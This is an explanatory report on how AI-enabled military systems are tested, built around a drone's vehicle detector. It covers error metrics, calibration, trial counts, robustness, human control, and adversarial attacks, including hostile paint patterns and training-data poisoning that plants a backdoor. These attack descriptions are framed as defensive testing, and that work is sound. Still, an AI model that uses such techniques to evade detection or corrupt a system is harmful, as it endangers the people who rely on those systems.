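A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent sounds low, yet more than two-thirds of the boxes on the operator's screen are wrong. Other objects outnumber military vehicles by 99 to one, so even a small share of them produces more boxes than the vehicles do. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are military vehicles, then

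precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same detector would have a precision of about 98 per cent on a test set in which half the objects are military vehicles. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure, but the reconnaissance unit would get 31 per cent precision where only one object in 100 is a target. To reach 90 per cent there, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

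Accuracy is even more misleading when targets are rare. A detector that never draws a box would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99 per cent, higher than the working detector's. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing partly guards against this by requiring test strategies to include precision and recall as well as accuracy, and to explain how the team will derive further metrics for the mission.

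Developers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A detector with 90 per cent recall and 60 per cent precision scores 72 per cent, and so does one with those figures reversed. A patrol worried about an ambush would probably want the first detector, because it misses less, while an artillery unit would want the second. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to check that the metric developers use in training reflects what users value.

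Average recall across several types of vehicle can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose the detector finds 855 of 900 lorries but only 45 of 100 rocket launchers. Pooling all the vehicles gives a recall of 90 per cent (the "micro-average"), while averaging the two types' rates gives 70 per cent (the "macro-average"). A commander could not tell from either figure that the detector misses most launchers.

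### Scoring the boxes

An object detector has to find objects as well as classify them, which makes the counting harder. Testers need a rule for when the box it draws around an object counts as correct. They usually divide the area where the detector's box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If a distant vehicle fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws a box of the right size but four pixels too far to the left, the result is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. This is below 0.5, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, even though an operator would find the box useful.

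True negatives are hard to count because a picture contains a vast number of places where the detector could have drawn a box and didn't. Testers can give the false-alarm rate as a percentage, such as 2 per cent, only if they have a list of the buses, tractors and other objects in view. Otherwise they report false alarms per picture or per hour of flight.

The detector also gives each box a score between 0 and 1, and the drone displays only boxes above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more vehicles but usually lets in more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. Suppose a set of pictures contains four vehicles and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth vehicle,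 which the detector never finds, counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. Some benchmarks smooth the precision values first and get slightly different figures. "Mean average precision" is the average over all the types of vehicle.

Average precision is useful for comparing detectors during development. But the drone will fly with one threshold, so an approving officer needs the precision and recall at that threshold. The best threshold depends on the mission. Plots of true positives against false alarms often have a "knee", beyond which each further detection brings many more false alarms. The Department of Defense warns that the knee, though it looks like a natural choice, may not be the most effective setting for the intended mission.

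If the drone also estimates each vehicle's position, testers need to measure how far off the estimates are. Suppose 99 estimates are off by 5 metres and one is off by 500. The mean error is about 10 metres, but the root mean square error is about 50 metres because it gives more weight to large errors, which matter most to anyone near the wrong position.

### Whether the scores mean what they seem to

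A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the boxes it marks "0.9" contain a military vehicle. An operator will probably read "0.9" as a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is real, but training doesn't guarantee calibration, and neural networks are often overconfident.

To check calibration, testers sort the boxes by score and compare each group's average score with the share that turned out to be right. The figures for 1,000 boxes might look like this:

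| Boxes | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the boxes gives an expected calibration error of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.087. This detector's scores are on average almost 9 percentage points too high. Developers can often correct this by rescaling the scores, without retraining the detector.

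Calibration can fail when a detector is used where targets are rarer. Suppose developers calibrated its scores on a set of objects, half of which were military vehicles. A score of 0.8 then means odds of four to one that the object is a military vehicle. If only one object in 100 is a military vehicle in the field, and each kind of object looks as it did during calibration, the odds fall to 4 to 99. The operator still sees 0.8, but the chance that the object is a military vehicle is about 4 per cent.

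Good calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 1% of the objects in a field are targets, a model that gives every object a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish targets from other objects. Testers therefore need to report calibration alongside precision and recall. The UK Ministry of Defence states that models should provide measures of uncertainty that stakeholders can understand, but the paragraph where it says this doesn't require anyone to check that the measures are accurate.

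### How many trials

The manufacturer's figure of 93 vehicles out of 100 is also less precise than it looks. Even if the hundred vehicles were a fair and independent sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 86 to 97 per cent.

An interval like this suits a detector that everyone expects to miss some vehicles. For something that should almost never happen, such as a box around a school bus, testers can require a run of trials with no failures at all. If the system performs correctly with probability *R* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is *Rⁿ*. To show a reliability of *R* with confidence *C*, the team needs enough trials that a system no better than *R* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. This gives

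*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*), rounded up

| Reliability to show | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a system makes no errors on twenty pictures taken in fog, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it is at least about 86 per cent reliable in fog. Adding another nine to the required reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten, whereas raising the confidence from 80 to 99 per cent less than triples it.

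"95 per cent confidence" means that a detector no better than the required level would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the detector is good enough. The 5 per cent limit no longer holds if the supplier can keep retaking the test. With ten independent attempts, a detector that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has about a 40 per cent chance of completing at least one run of 299 trials without a failure.

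A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A detector that is 99.5 per cent reliable fails half as often as the requirement allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The team can instead allow two failures in 628 trials, which gives the ministry the same protection and raises that detector's chance of passing to about 39 per cent. But the team has to choose the rule before it sees any results. Switching from the 299-trial rule to the other after a failure would give the detector a second chance that the calculation doesn't include.

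Running this many trials is manageable with pictures on a computer but daunting with flights. Each result from the formula also applies to only one mix of conditions. To show 99 per cent reliability separately in each of the 16 combinations in the pairwise plan, the team would need 16 × 299, or 4,784, clean trials. The Department of Defense notes that in some systems the government cannot query the model by itself, so each trial has to run the larger system around it. The department's manual on operational testing tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's own tests and simulation results. This can save many flights, provided the earlier tests used the same version of the detector.

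### Three thousand frames, thirty flights

Video frames from one flight show the same vehicles in the same light, so if the detector handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly as well. If the team takes 100 frames from each of 30 flights, it therefore has less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would provide, even though its total exceeds the 2,995 needed to show 99.9 per cent reliability.

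Statisticians describe this with the within-flight correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the frames of a flight are independent and 1 if they all give the same result. With *N* frames in total and *m* frames per flight, the effective number of independent trials is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.3, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 98 independent trials. By the previous formula, 98 trials without a failure show a reliability of about 97 per cent. The team can therefore rule out a failure rate above roughly 3 per cent, not above 0.1 per cent as it had hoped.

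Taking more frames from the same flights hardly helps. However many frames the team takes per flight, the effective number cannexceed 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. If the team flies 60 times and takes 50 frames from each flight, the total is still 3,000 frames, but they now count as about 191 trials.

The correlation *ρ* is hard to estimate because a test with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster. The team must take *ρ* from an earlier test in which the detector failed. The formula also describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only an approximation for a run without failures. A cautious team would count each flight as one trial. Thirty clean flights show, at 95 per cent confidence, that at least about 90 per cent of flights will be clean. This claim is safer than claiming that 99.9 per cent of frames will be clean, but much weaker.

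### From consequences to a pass mark

The statistics determine how many trials are needed to show that a system meets a target, but not what the target should be. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to set performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate that the system meets them, to a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk" of failure. Requirements should also include meaningful measures of acceptable performance in testing and in operation. JSP 936 accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable.

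Testers can work backwards from an acceptable outcome to a maximum error rate. Suppose a brigade's drones will fly over 50,000 civilian vehicles a year, and the risk owner will accept at most five a year that the detector marks wrongly and the analyst fails to catch. If the analyst catches 95 per cent of the detector's wrong marks, the detector may mark at most 5 ÷ (50,000 × 0.05), or 0.2 per cent, of civilian vehicles. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run the detector on 1,497 independent civilian vehicles without it marking any of them.

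The analyst's 95 per cent is the weakest figure in this calculation. If the analyst catches only half of the wrong boxes, 50 errors a year will still get through even when the detector meets its target. The team therefore has to test the analyst too, and check whether a better model score leads to a better result for the unit. CNAS cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and considers it good industrial practice to revise the metrics during development.

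### The equivalence argument

The UK Ministry of Defence offers another way to set the target when software replaces people or older equipment. If the existing performance targets are acceptable, the team may be able to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) to them. In the ministry's example, software that plans a vehicle's route should carry no greater risk of failure than the person who used to plan it. *Measuring Reliability*, one of the discussion cards for project teams, states that AI that replaces people or established methods must perform at least as reliably as they do.

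Comparing a detector with human analysts has merit. If analysts miss 20 per cent of vehicles and the detector misses 10 per cent, rejecting the detector because it is imperfect would leave soldiers with the worse of the two. The comparison also gives a team a starting point when nobody can say in the abstract what miss rate is acceptable.

Comparing a detector with human analysts requires a measured baseline, and armies may not know how many vehicles their analysts miss. The Department of Defense is sceptical of requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because people vary widely and the wording doesn't specify whether the detector must match the best analyst or the average one, on a good day or a typical one. A baseline set by tired analysts working with poor pictures would make the requirement easier for a supplier to meet.

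Measuring the baseline also requires a larger trial, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the analysts and the detector each find 90 per cent of vehicles, and the ministry wants to rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector is more than 2 percentage points worse. For an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the trial needs about 2,800 vehicles for the analysts and the same number for the detector. With a margin of 5 points, about 450 each would be enough. Testing both on the same pictures usually lowers these numbers, because some pictures are easy or hard for both.

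A more serious weakness is that two equal averages can hide very different failures. Take 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are under camouflage nets:

| | Missed in the open (of 800) | Missed under nets (of 200) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 100 |
| Detector | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (40%) | 100 |

Average performance over past conditions is a poor guide when an opponent can choose the future ones. The detector is equivalent overall and better in the open, but an enemy who learns that it often misses vehicles under nets can put every vehicle under one, and the detector will then miss 40 per cent of them.

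Copies of the same software share blind spots. If two analysts each miss 10 per cent of vehicles independently, they will both miss a given vehicle only 1 per cent of the time. Two drones using the same detector, also with a 10 per cent miss rate, could both miss it almost 10 per cent of the time if they have nearly the same view. An army that replaces many analysts with one model therefore loses some of the protection it had because they made different mistakes, even if the model is as accurate as each of them.

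If drones examine ten times as many objects as the analysts did, the same false-alarm rate will produce ten times as many false alarms. JSP 936 doesn't specify whether risk should be "no greater" per decision or per year.

The UK Ministry of Defence has some safeguards against these problems. Teams must consider whether existing targets are still acceptable and analyse hazards that the AI introduces. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry also sees a need for recorded and agreed arguments that weigh AI against other approaches. A drone team could use GALE responsibly if it compared the detector with analysts on the same pictures under each condition, and reported misses and false alarms separately. Comparing only overall averages should not be enough for approval.

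### Who writes the number

Since neither the British directive nor the American manual sets a numerical pass mark, somebody else has to supply the figure:

| | Published rule | Who sets the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Test strategies must include accuracy, precision and recall | Each programme, through its requirements process |
| United Kingdom | Teams must define targets and demonstrate them | Each project, with the risk owner judging the evidence |
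| NATO | Certification standard apparently unfinished | Member countries, or project owners in NATO's own bodies |
| India | ETAI criteria unpublished | Not public |

According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a US Air Force programme office develops the test and evaluation master plan that contains its system's reliability thresholds. The office that wants the system delivered therefore also writes down the figure the system has to reach. The Department of Defense wants testers to help establish the minimum acceptable levels, which gives someone outside that office a say.

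*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, finds that controls for AI often exist in policy but don't consistently reach the guidance that programmes follow. Programmes whose officials don't already know what to ask for are more likely to depend on local expertise or on approaches the contractor defines. A contractor could then propose accuracy as the measure and a test set full of military vehicles, and a programme office without AI specialists might not notice the problem.

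Differences between programmes justify separate recall targets, but not separate confidence levels or rules for counting trials. The UK ministry already has five ethical risk ratings and could attach a minimum confidence level to each. Currently, one team could interpret "commensurate with the risk" as requiring 161 clean trials and another as requiring 459, for the same detector and the same 99 per cent target. A rule that frames from one flight don't count as independent trials would apply equally to every project that uses video.

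The Department of Defense expects that fuller testing of AI systems will let programmes trade a shortfall on one written threshold against better results elsewhere, as long as the mission still succeeds. A drone that finds 87 per cent of vehicles instead of the required 90 might be worth having if it raises far fewer false alarms than planned. But if the programme office decides which trades to accept only after seeing the results, it can find a reason to pass almost any detector.

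## How robustness and resistance to attack are measured

A reliability figure holds only for conditions like those of the test. Even if the drone's detector does find 90 per cent of vehicles over open country by day, mud on the lens, snow on the ground or a tank in specially designed paint could greatly reduce that figure. Testers need a different method for each, because mud degrades the picture of a familiar scene, snow takes the drone outside its operating domain, and the paint comes from an opponent who is looking for weak spots and will try again if one pattern fails.

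People call a detector "robust" if it copes with any of these. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the word for the snow case and puts most of the paint problem under "secure". The US Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems also defines robustness for a whole system, as the extent to which its design avoids unacceptable performance across the entire mission. No single test measures this. The detector's worst errors may occur in conditions the drone rarely meets or at the moments that decide the mission, so a commander can't judge how robust the drone is from a robustness score for the detector alone.

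In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) warned that many machine-learned systems had proved brittle and that the Department of Defense needed a methodical way to evaluate them before fielding. In 2026 the department's test office described the methods and tools as "still emerging" on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

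### Degraded pictures

To test for degradation, testers take labelled pictures, spoil them by a measured amount and see how far performance drops. They repeat this for blur, noise, glare and sensor faults such as dead rows of pixels, each at rising severity. For blur, the results might look like this:

| Blur (pixels) | Recall | False alarms per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 4 |
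| 4 | 81% | 6 |
| 6 | 52% | 9 |
| 8 | 20% | 3 |

Average recall over the four blurred levels is about 60 per cent, which describes none of them well. A more useful result to report is the amount of blur at which recall drops below what the mission requires. If the mission requires 80 per cent, this detector fails somewhere between four and six pixels of blur. False alarms fall at eight pixels because the detector draws hardly any boxes by then, so the fall is not an improvement.

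The team also has to relate pixels of blur to flying conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 20 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground and nothing stabilises the camera, the picture has four pixels of blur. At 30 metres a second it has six. At dusk the camera may need twice the exposure, which gives eight pixels of blur even at 20 metres a second. The team can therefore use the curve to set a speed limit for the operator.

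Degrading images in software is easy, but the team should check artificial effects, such as simulated fog, against real degradation, for example by making a few flights with a deliberately dirty lens. Faults also occur together, so the team should test some combinations, such as blur with noise.

Testers can run some checks without knowing the correct output. The Department of Defense suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output responds as it should to a change in the input. For example, the boxes an object detector draws should move to the mirrored positions if testers mirror the picture, and stay where they are if testers brighten it slightly. In its manual on operational testing, the Department also mentions differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same input and treat disagreements as signs of a fault.

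Metamorphic and differential testing both suit an army that has thousands of unlabelled pictures and few people to label them. They can reveal faults, but they can't replace measuring recall, because a detector passes the metamorphic test if it misses the same tank before and after the picture is changed, and two detectors pass the differential test if they both miss it.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Because the designers never promised high recall over snow, the test there is whether the system detects that something is wrong, and what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected" inputs outside the intended design. It limits the requirement to expected inputs because nobody can list every possible one. For the drone, a reasonable list might include snow, open water, a burnt-out town and a camera that sends only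 black frames. Testers can add fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs, to find failures that nobody thought to list.

A monitor usually scores how unfamiliar each picture is and raises a warning if the score is above a threshold. The Department of Defense suggests that monitors check whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input alters the result.

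Testers then run the monitor on familiar and unfamiliar pictures and report how often it flags each kind. It might flag 80 per cent of snow pictures and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If one picture in 100 is unfamiliar in service, 10,000 pictures would produce 80 justified warnings and 495 false ones. Operators would soon ignore the warnings. Because snow tends to last for a whole flight, the designers could have the drone warn only when the monitor flags most of the last 50 frames. That should remove most of the false warnings, provided they are scattered through the flight.

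The score depends heavily on which unfamiliar pictures are chosen. Snow is easy to flag because it looks nothing like summer pasture, whereas a new model of lorry on a familiar road is much harder. Developers who know that the test will use snow can also tune the monitor to detect it, so some of the scenes should be kept from them until the test. The independent test set described in the Department of Defense's manual can supply these scenes.

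A warning is only half of the required behaviour. The UK Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A drone that fails safe might remove all boxes and tell the operator to search the raw video. One that fails operational might keep drawing boxes but mark them as doubtful, which a patrol under fire may prefer to no boxes at all. (In some designs a simpler, trusted component takes over, an arrangement known as runtime assurance.)

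Testers should count how often the whole safeguard works, including the operator's response to the warning. If the drone gives a warning on 80 of 100 flights over snow and the operator switches to raw video on 60 of those 80, the safeguard has worked on 60 of the 100 flights.

### Deliberate attack

Testing with random noise is a poor substitute for testing with deliberate attacks. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million numbers. A very simple model might multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and classify the picture as showing a vehicle if the total is high enough. Suppose all the weights have the same size *w*, some positive and some negative. If each of *n* numbers moves up or down at random by *ε*, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically moves by about *wε*√*n*. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every number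 by *ε* in the harmful direction. This moves the total by *wεn*, which is √*n* times as far, or about 1,100 times for this picture.

Neural networks are more complicated, but the comparison helps explain why a detector that works well on visibly noisy images can fail after a change too small to see.

Testers measure resistance to such attacks with two related rates, recall under attack and the attack success rate. Suppose the detector finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles in clean pictures, but only 540 of those 900 after testers attack the pictures. If the attack doesn't reveal any of the other 100, recall under attack is 540 of 1,000, or 54 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of correct results that the attack spoils, here 360 of 900, or 40 per cent. A supplier who divides by all 1,000 vehicles can report 36 per cent for the same test, so the report has to state the denominator.

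Neither rate means much unless the report also states how hard the attacker had to work:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Effort to report |
|---|---|---|
| Digital perturbation | Numbers in the picture or video feed | Largest change per pixel, number of attempts, knowledge of the model |
| Physical patch | The vehicle or its surroundings | Area covered, and the distances and angles at which it works |
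| Poisoned training data | Pictures or labels before training | Share of the data altered, access to the supply chain |

A low attack success rate may only mean that the testers' attack was weak. Testers can check for this by letting the attack change the pictures without limit. If it still fails when it could replace a tank with a blank field, the attack software is at fault. Even a competent attack gives only an upper limit on the detector's performance against an enemy, who may find a better attack.

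Digital perturbation is the easiest of these attacks to test, but it is probably not the most likely one against a drone, because the enemy must first get into the video feed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks. It also warns that Air Force testers cannot test for every possible breach, and calls for defence in depth.

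### The painted vehicle

An enemy can try to fool a drone's detector by painting a pattern on a vehicle, without any access to the drone. To test for this, the team could park three groups of identical vehicles: some bare, some with the hostile pattern, and some with a plain patch of the same size. The plain patch lets the team separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of the bare vehicles, 84 per cent of those with a plain patch and 50 per cent of those with the pattern. Covering part of the vehicle then accounts for 6 percentage points of the drop, and the pattern itself accounts for the other 34.

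The drone should also pass at several heights and angles, because a pattern that works from directly above may fail from the side.

Such tests need realistic targets. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report on fiscal year 2025, recommends that test ranges have enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that the enemy typically uses. The recommendation concerns air-defence systems, but testing a vehicle detector would require much the same replicas. DOT&E also wants cyber test teams to have more expertise in attack and defence methods based on machine learning.

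The chapter lists what testers need but gives no robustness scores. Outsiders are now unlikely to see such scores for a named American system because, according to two members of Congress, DOT&E has removed its public reports from its website.

Simulation can extend a trial that has only a dozen painted vehicles. The Department of Defense recommends an automated search for worst cases, but this requires an accredited simulation, which is hard to achieve here. If simulated paint reflects light differently from real paint, the search may miss patterns that work on the range and find ones that don't.

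### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training pictures or their labels before the drone is built. This may make the detector worse in general, or it may plant a backdoor that makes the detector miss any vehicle with a particular mark on its roof. A backdoor is harder to find because the detector works normally on every vehicle without the mark, so a detector with one could still score 93 per cent on an independent test set.

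Testers who know what mark an attacker planted in the data can measure how often it works. Usually they don't know, so they have to examine the data. The Department of Defense suggests statistical exploration, which can uncover outliers and other anomalies, though a careful attacker may leave no statistical trace. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to assure and record the data's provenance from collection until the AI uses it. A complete record makes tampering harder, but it doesn't test the data itself.

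A better test of these safeguards is to attack them. A trusted team could plant 50 poisoned pictures in a copy of the training set and ask the developer's staff to find them. If they find 40, their checks catch about 80 per cent of that kind of poison. Training a model on the copy with those 40 removed would then show how much damage the other ten do. The American guidebook mentions a similar use of simulation, in which testers generate data modified in ways that could cause harmful learning.

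The compulsory live-fire attacks in the Department of Defense's manual also include interrogation, extraction and "counter-AI techniques". Some of these terms are so loose that two test teams could follow the manual and run quite different tests. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis, but security researchers use the word for stealing a model, or the data behind it, by sending the model many queries.

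### The Pentagon's shared test software

Few programme offices could write all this software themselves. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the Pentagon's attempt to provide it centrally, as a set of libraries in the programming language Python. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide presentation from February of that year, lists the components. These are the most relevant to the drone:

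| Tool | Developer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Degrades pictures realistically, using models of the sensor |
| rAI Toolbox | MIT | Alters pictures to test robustness |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Provides a library of attacks and defences |
| Armory | Two Six | Runs evaluations of attacks at scale |
| Dataset analysis library | ARiA | Compares data sets for similarity, drift and complexity |
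| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Maps which parts of a picture influenced the result |

Other tools divide data sets, look for wrong labels and turn results into standard PowerPoint reports. For teams without their own computing platform, CDAO offered one called RAVEN, which stores models and runs the tests in sequence. Several of the tools, including IBM's attack library, were already open source, so part of JATIC's value is that it makes separate programs work together.

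JATIC is meant for working-level testers who may know little about machine learning. CDAO aimed to get them to roughly an "80-90% solution". Access to the shared site requires an email address from the military, another part of the government or a government-sponsored research centre. The presentation reports widespread interest in common test infrastructure, but gives no user numbers.

CDAO limited JATIC to testing models, at first those that classify pictures or detect objects in them. JATIC therefore suits the drone's detector well but does not cover the rest of the drone. CDAO itself named a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as one of three key problems. A tester can use JATIC to blur 10,000 pictures in an afternoon, but finding out whether real paint hides a tank requires a physical trial on a range.

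CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* web page still listed JATIC as a resource in July 2026. On 13 November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, but not JATIC. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only two officials. JATIC has probably survived the renaming, but outsiders can't easily find out who runs it or whether anyone is adding tools.

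A newer project may overlap with JATIC. DefenseScoop reports that US agencies want an evaluation system that can test how models perform in difficult conditions and that works on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. Executive Gov describes what appears to be the same project under the name "Mystic Depot", with a March deadline for vendors. Unlike JATIC's first tools, the new system should also assess whether people and machines do better together than either does alone.

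### What a proof can cover

Every test described so far uses a limited number of pictures. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods as a supplement because a proof can cover infinitely many. For example, a tiny model might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, and report a vehicle whenever 3*a* − 2*b* + 0.2 is above zero. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the total is 0.9. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the total can fall by at most 0.3 + 0.2, to 0.4, so the model will report a vehicle for every input in that range. If each can change by 0.2, the total can fall to −0.1, so the guarantee no longer holds.

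Real networks have many layers, so the calculation quickly becomes too large. In the guidebook's example of success, researchers used a tool called Neurify to verify safety properties of a 10,000-neuron network. A network of that size can be useful in some safety-critical jobs, but it is orders of magnitude smaller than a language model.

Rounding is also a problem because most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, while many models use low-precision numbers. A proof about the detector on a workstation may therefore not hold for the compressed version on the drone.

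Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the network as a black box. The developer adds random noise to a picture many times, runs a classifier on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer comes up with probability *p*, which must be more than one half, that answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the picture by less than

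*r* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.25, *r* is about 0.32.

The formula comes from a worst-case bound. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the probability of the winning answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). This bound stays above one half, so the answer keeps its majority, as long as *d* is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

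The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 therefore covers a change of 0.32 to a single colour value, or about 82 of the usual 255 brightness steps. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 640-by-640 picture, the radius covers less than a tenth of one step per value. Changing every value by one step, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of about 4.3, far outside the guarantee.

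A change of paint falls even further outside the guarantee. If a distant tank fills only 10 by 10 pixels and new paint changes each of its 300 colour values by 0.3, the distance is √(300 × 0.3²), or about 5.2, which is 16 times the guaranteed radius. The detector might still find the tank, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

The guarantee also applies to only one picture at a time, and the answer it keeps unchanged may be wrong. Developers also have to estimate *p*. Even if the system gives the same answer for 100 noisy copies, developers can be 99.9 per cent confident only that *p* is above about 0.93, which gives a radius of 0.375. A hundred runs per picture is a lot for a drone's small processor. More noise would enlarge the radius if *p* stayed the same, but a vehicle ten pixels wide might already disappear in noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

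### Which tests are compulsory

| | Degraded inputs | Outside the operating domain | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testers must study degraded states with the help of simulation | The independent test set should contain unfamiliar examples | Live-fire testers must include attacks |
| United Kingdom | Teams must test realistic edge cases within the domain | Teams must demonstrate safe behaviour | Teams must analyse attacks and assure behaviour where they can reasonably expect them |
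| NATO | Part of the reliability principle, with no finished standard | No finished standard | NATO has urged members to develop "stress-test" audits |
| India | ETAI criteria unpublished | ETAI criteria unpublished | ETAI criteria unpublished |

The American rules are strictest on attack and the British ones on unfamiliar inputs. The British security paragraphs call for analysis, measures to reduce the openings for attack, and a report to the risk owner on known vulnerabilities that remain. A team might satisfy these with documents alone, but the UK Ministry of Defence also requires demonstrations both inside and outside the system's operating domain. A tank painted to fool the system must fall either inside or outside that domain, so a strict approver could insist on a trial with painted vehicles.

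Voluntary American documents go further than the binding ones in some respects. In the Responsible AI Toolkit, CDAO asks whether the team has tested the system against natural and adversarial perturbations, attack, drift, poisoned data, human error and misuse. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists adversarial testing among its methods.

As with reliability, neither the American manual nor the British directive sets a numerical pass mark, and the UK ministry has not announced one for its Model Arena. A useful pass mark would state both the score and the size of the disturbance, for example 80 per cent recall with four pixels of blur, or 70 per cent with a hostile pattern on up to one square metre of the vehicle. The programme also has to set the pass mark before training begins. The Department of Defense notes that developers can often improve a model's worst case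 only by accepting a lower average, and if the contract specifies only the average, they have little reason to improve the worst case.

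## Human control, explanation and fairness

A contract can set a pass mark for a drone's recall in fog or against paint meant to fool it, but it is harder to set one for whether people control the drone, understand it, use it fairly and answer for its mistakes. Testers can measure some of this if they test the crew along with the software.

### Dividing the work

Paragraph 125 of JSP 936 requires British teams to analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. The analysis must show that people remain in control of the system's effects and accountable for them. It also supports safety cases and legal reviews. For the drone, the team might write that the detector proposes boxes, the operator accepts or rejects each one, and only accepted boxes go to the artillery.

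That document makes the operator responsible for catching wrong boxes, but doesn't show that the operator can do it. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore also requires teams to involve users in testing, including after retraining, and to write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria that each project sets for itself.

American testers have more detailed advice. CDAO identified 13 concepts in human-systems integration, and the Department of Defense lists a recommended action for each in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems. Six of them could apply to the drone as follows:

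| Concept | Recommended action | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what users know about the system's limits | Ask operators to predict how the detector will do over snow, then compare with its results |
| Situational awareness | Use measures beyond users' own reports | Blank the screen and ask where the vehicles are |
| Trust and reliance | Compare reliance with performance across conditions | Count accepted boxes, right and wrong, in clear air and in fog |
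| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload | Double the number of boxes per minute |
| Function allocation | Require programmes to submit one with the assurance case | Check that the written division of work matches what crews do |
| Training quality | Test representative users, not engineers or "golden" crews | Use an ordinary reconnaissance crew |

CDAO knows of no off-the-shelf way to measure emergent behaviour (behaviour that appears only when several people and systems interact) or the effect of explanations. The Department of Defense also considers the metrics for how well people and machines work together incomplete.

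### What a 35-point gap shows

Suppose that in a trial, operators accept 95 per cent of the detector's correct boxes and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If they clicked without looking, the two rates would be about equal. The 35-percentage-point gap shows that they can tell right boxes from wrong ones to some extent, but they still accept most of the wrong ones, which is known as over-reliance or automation bias.

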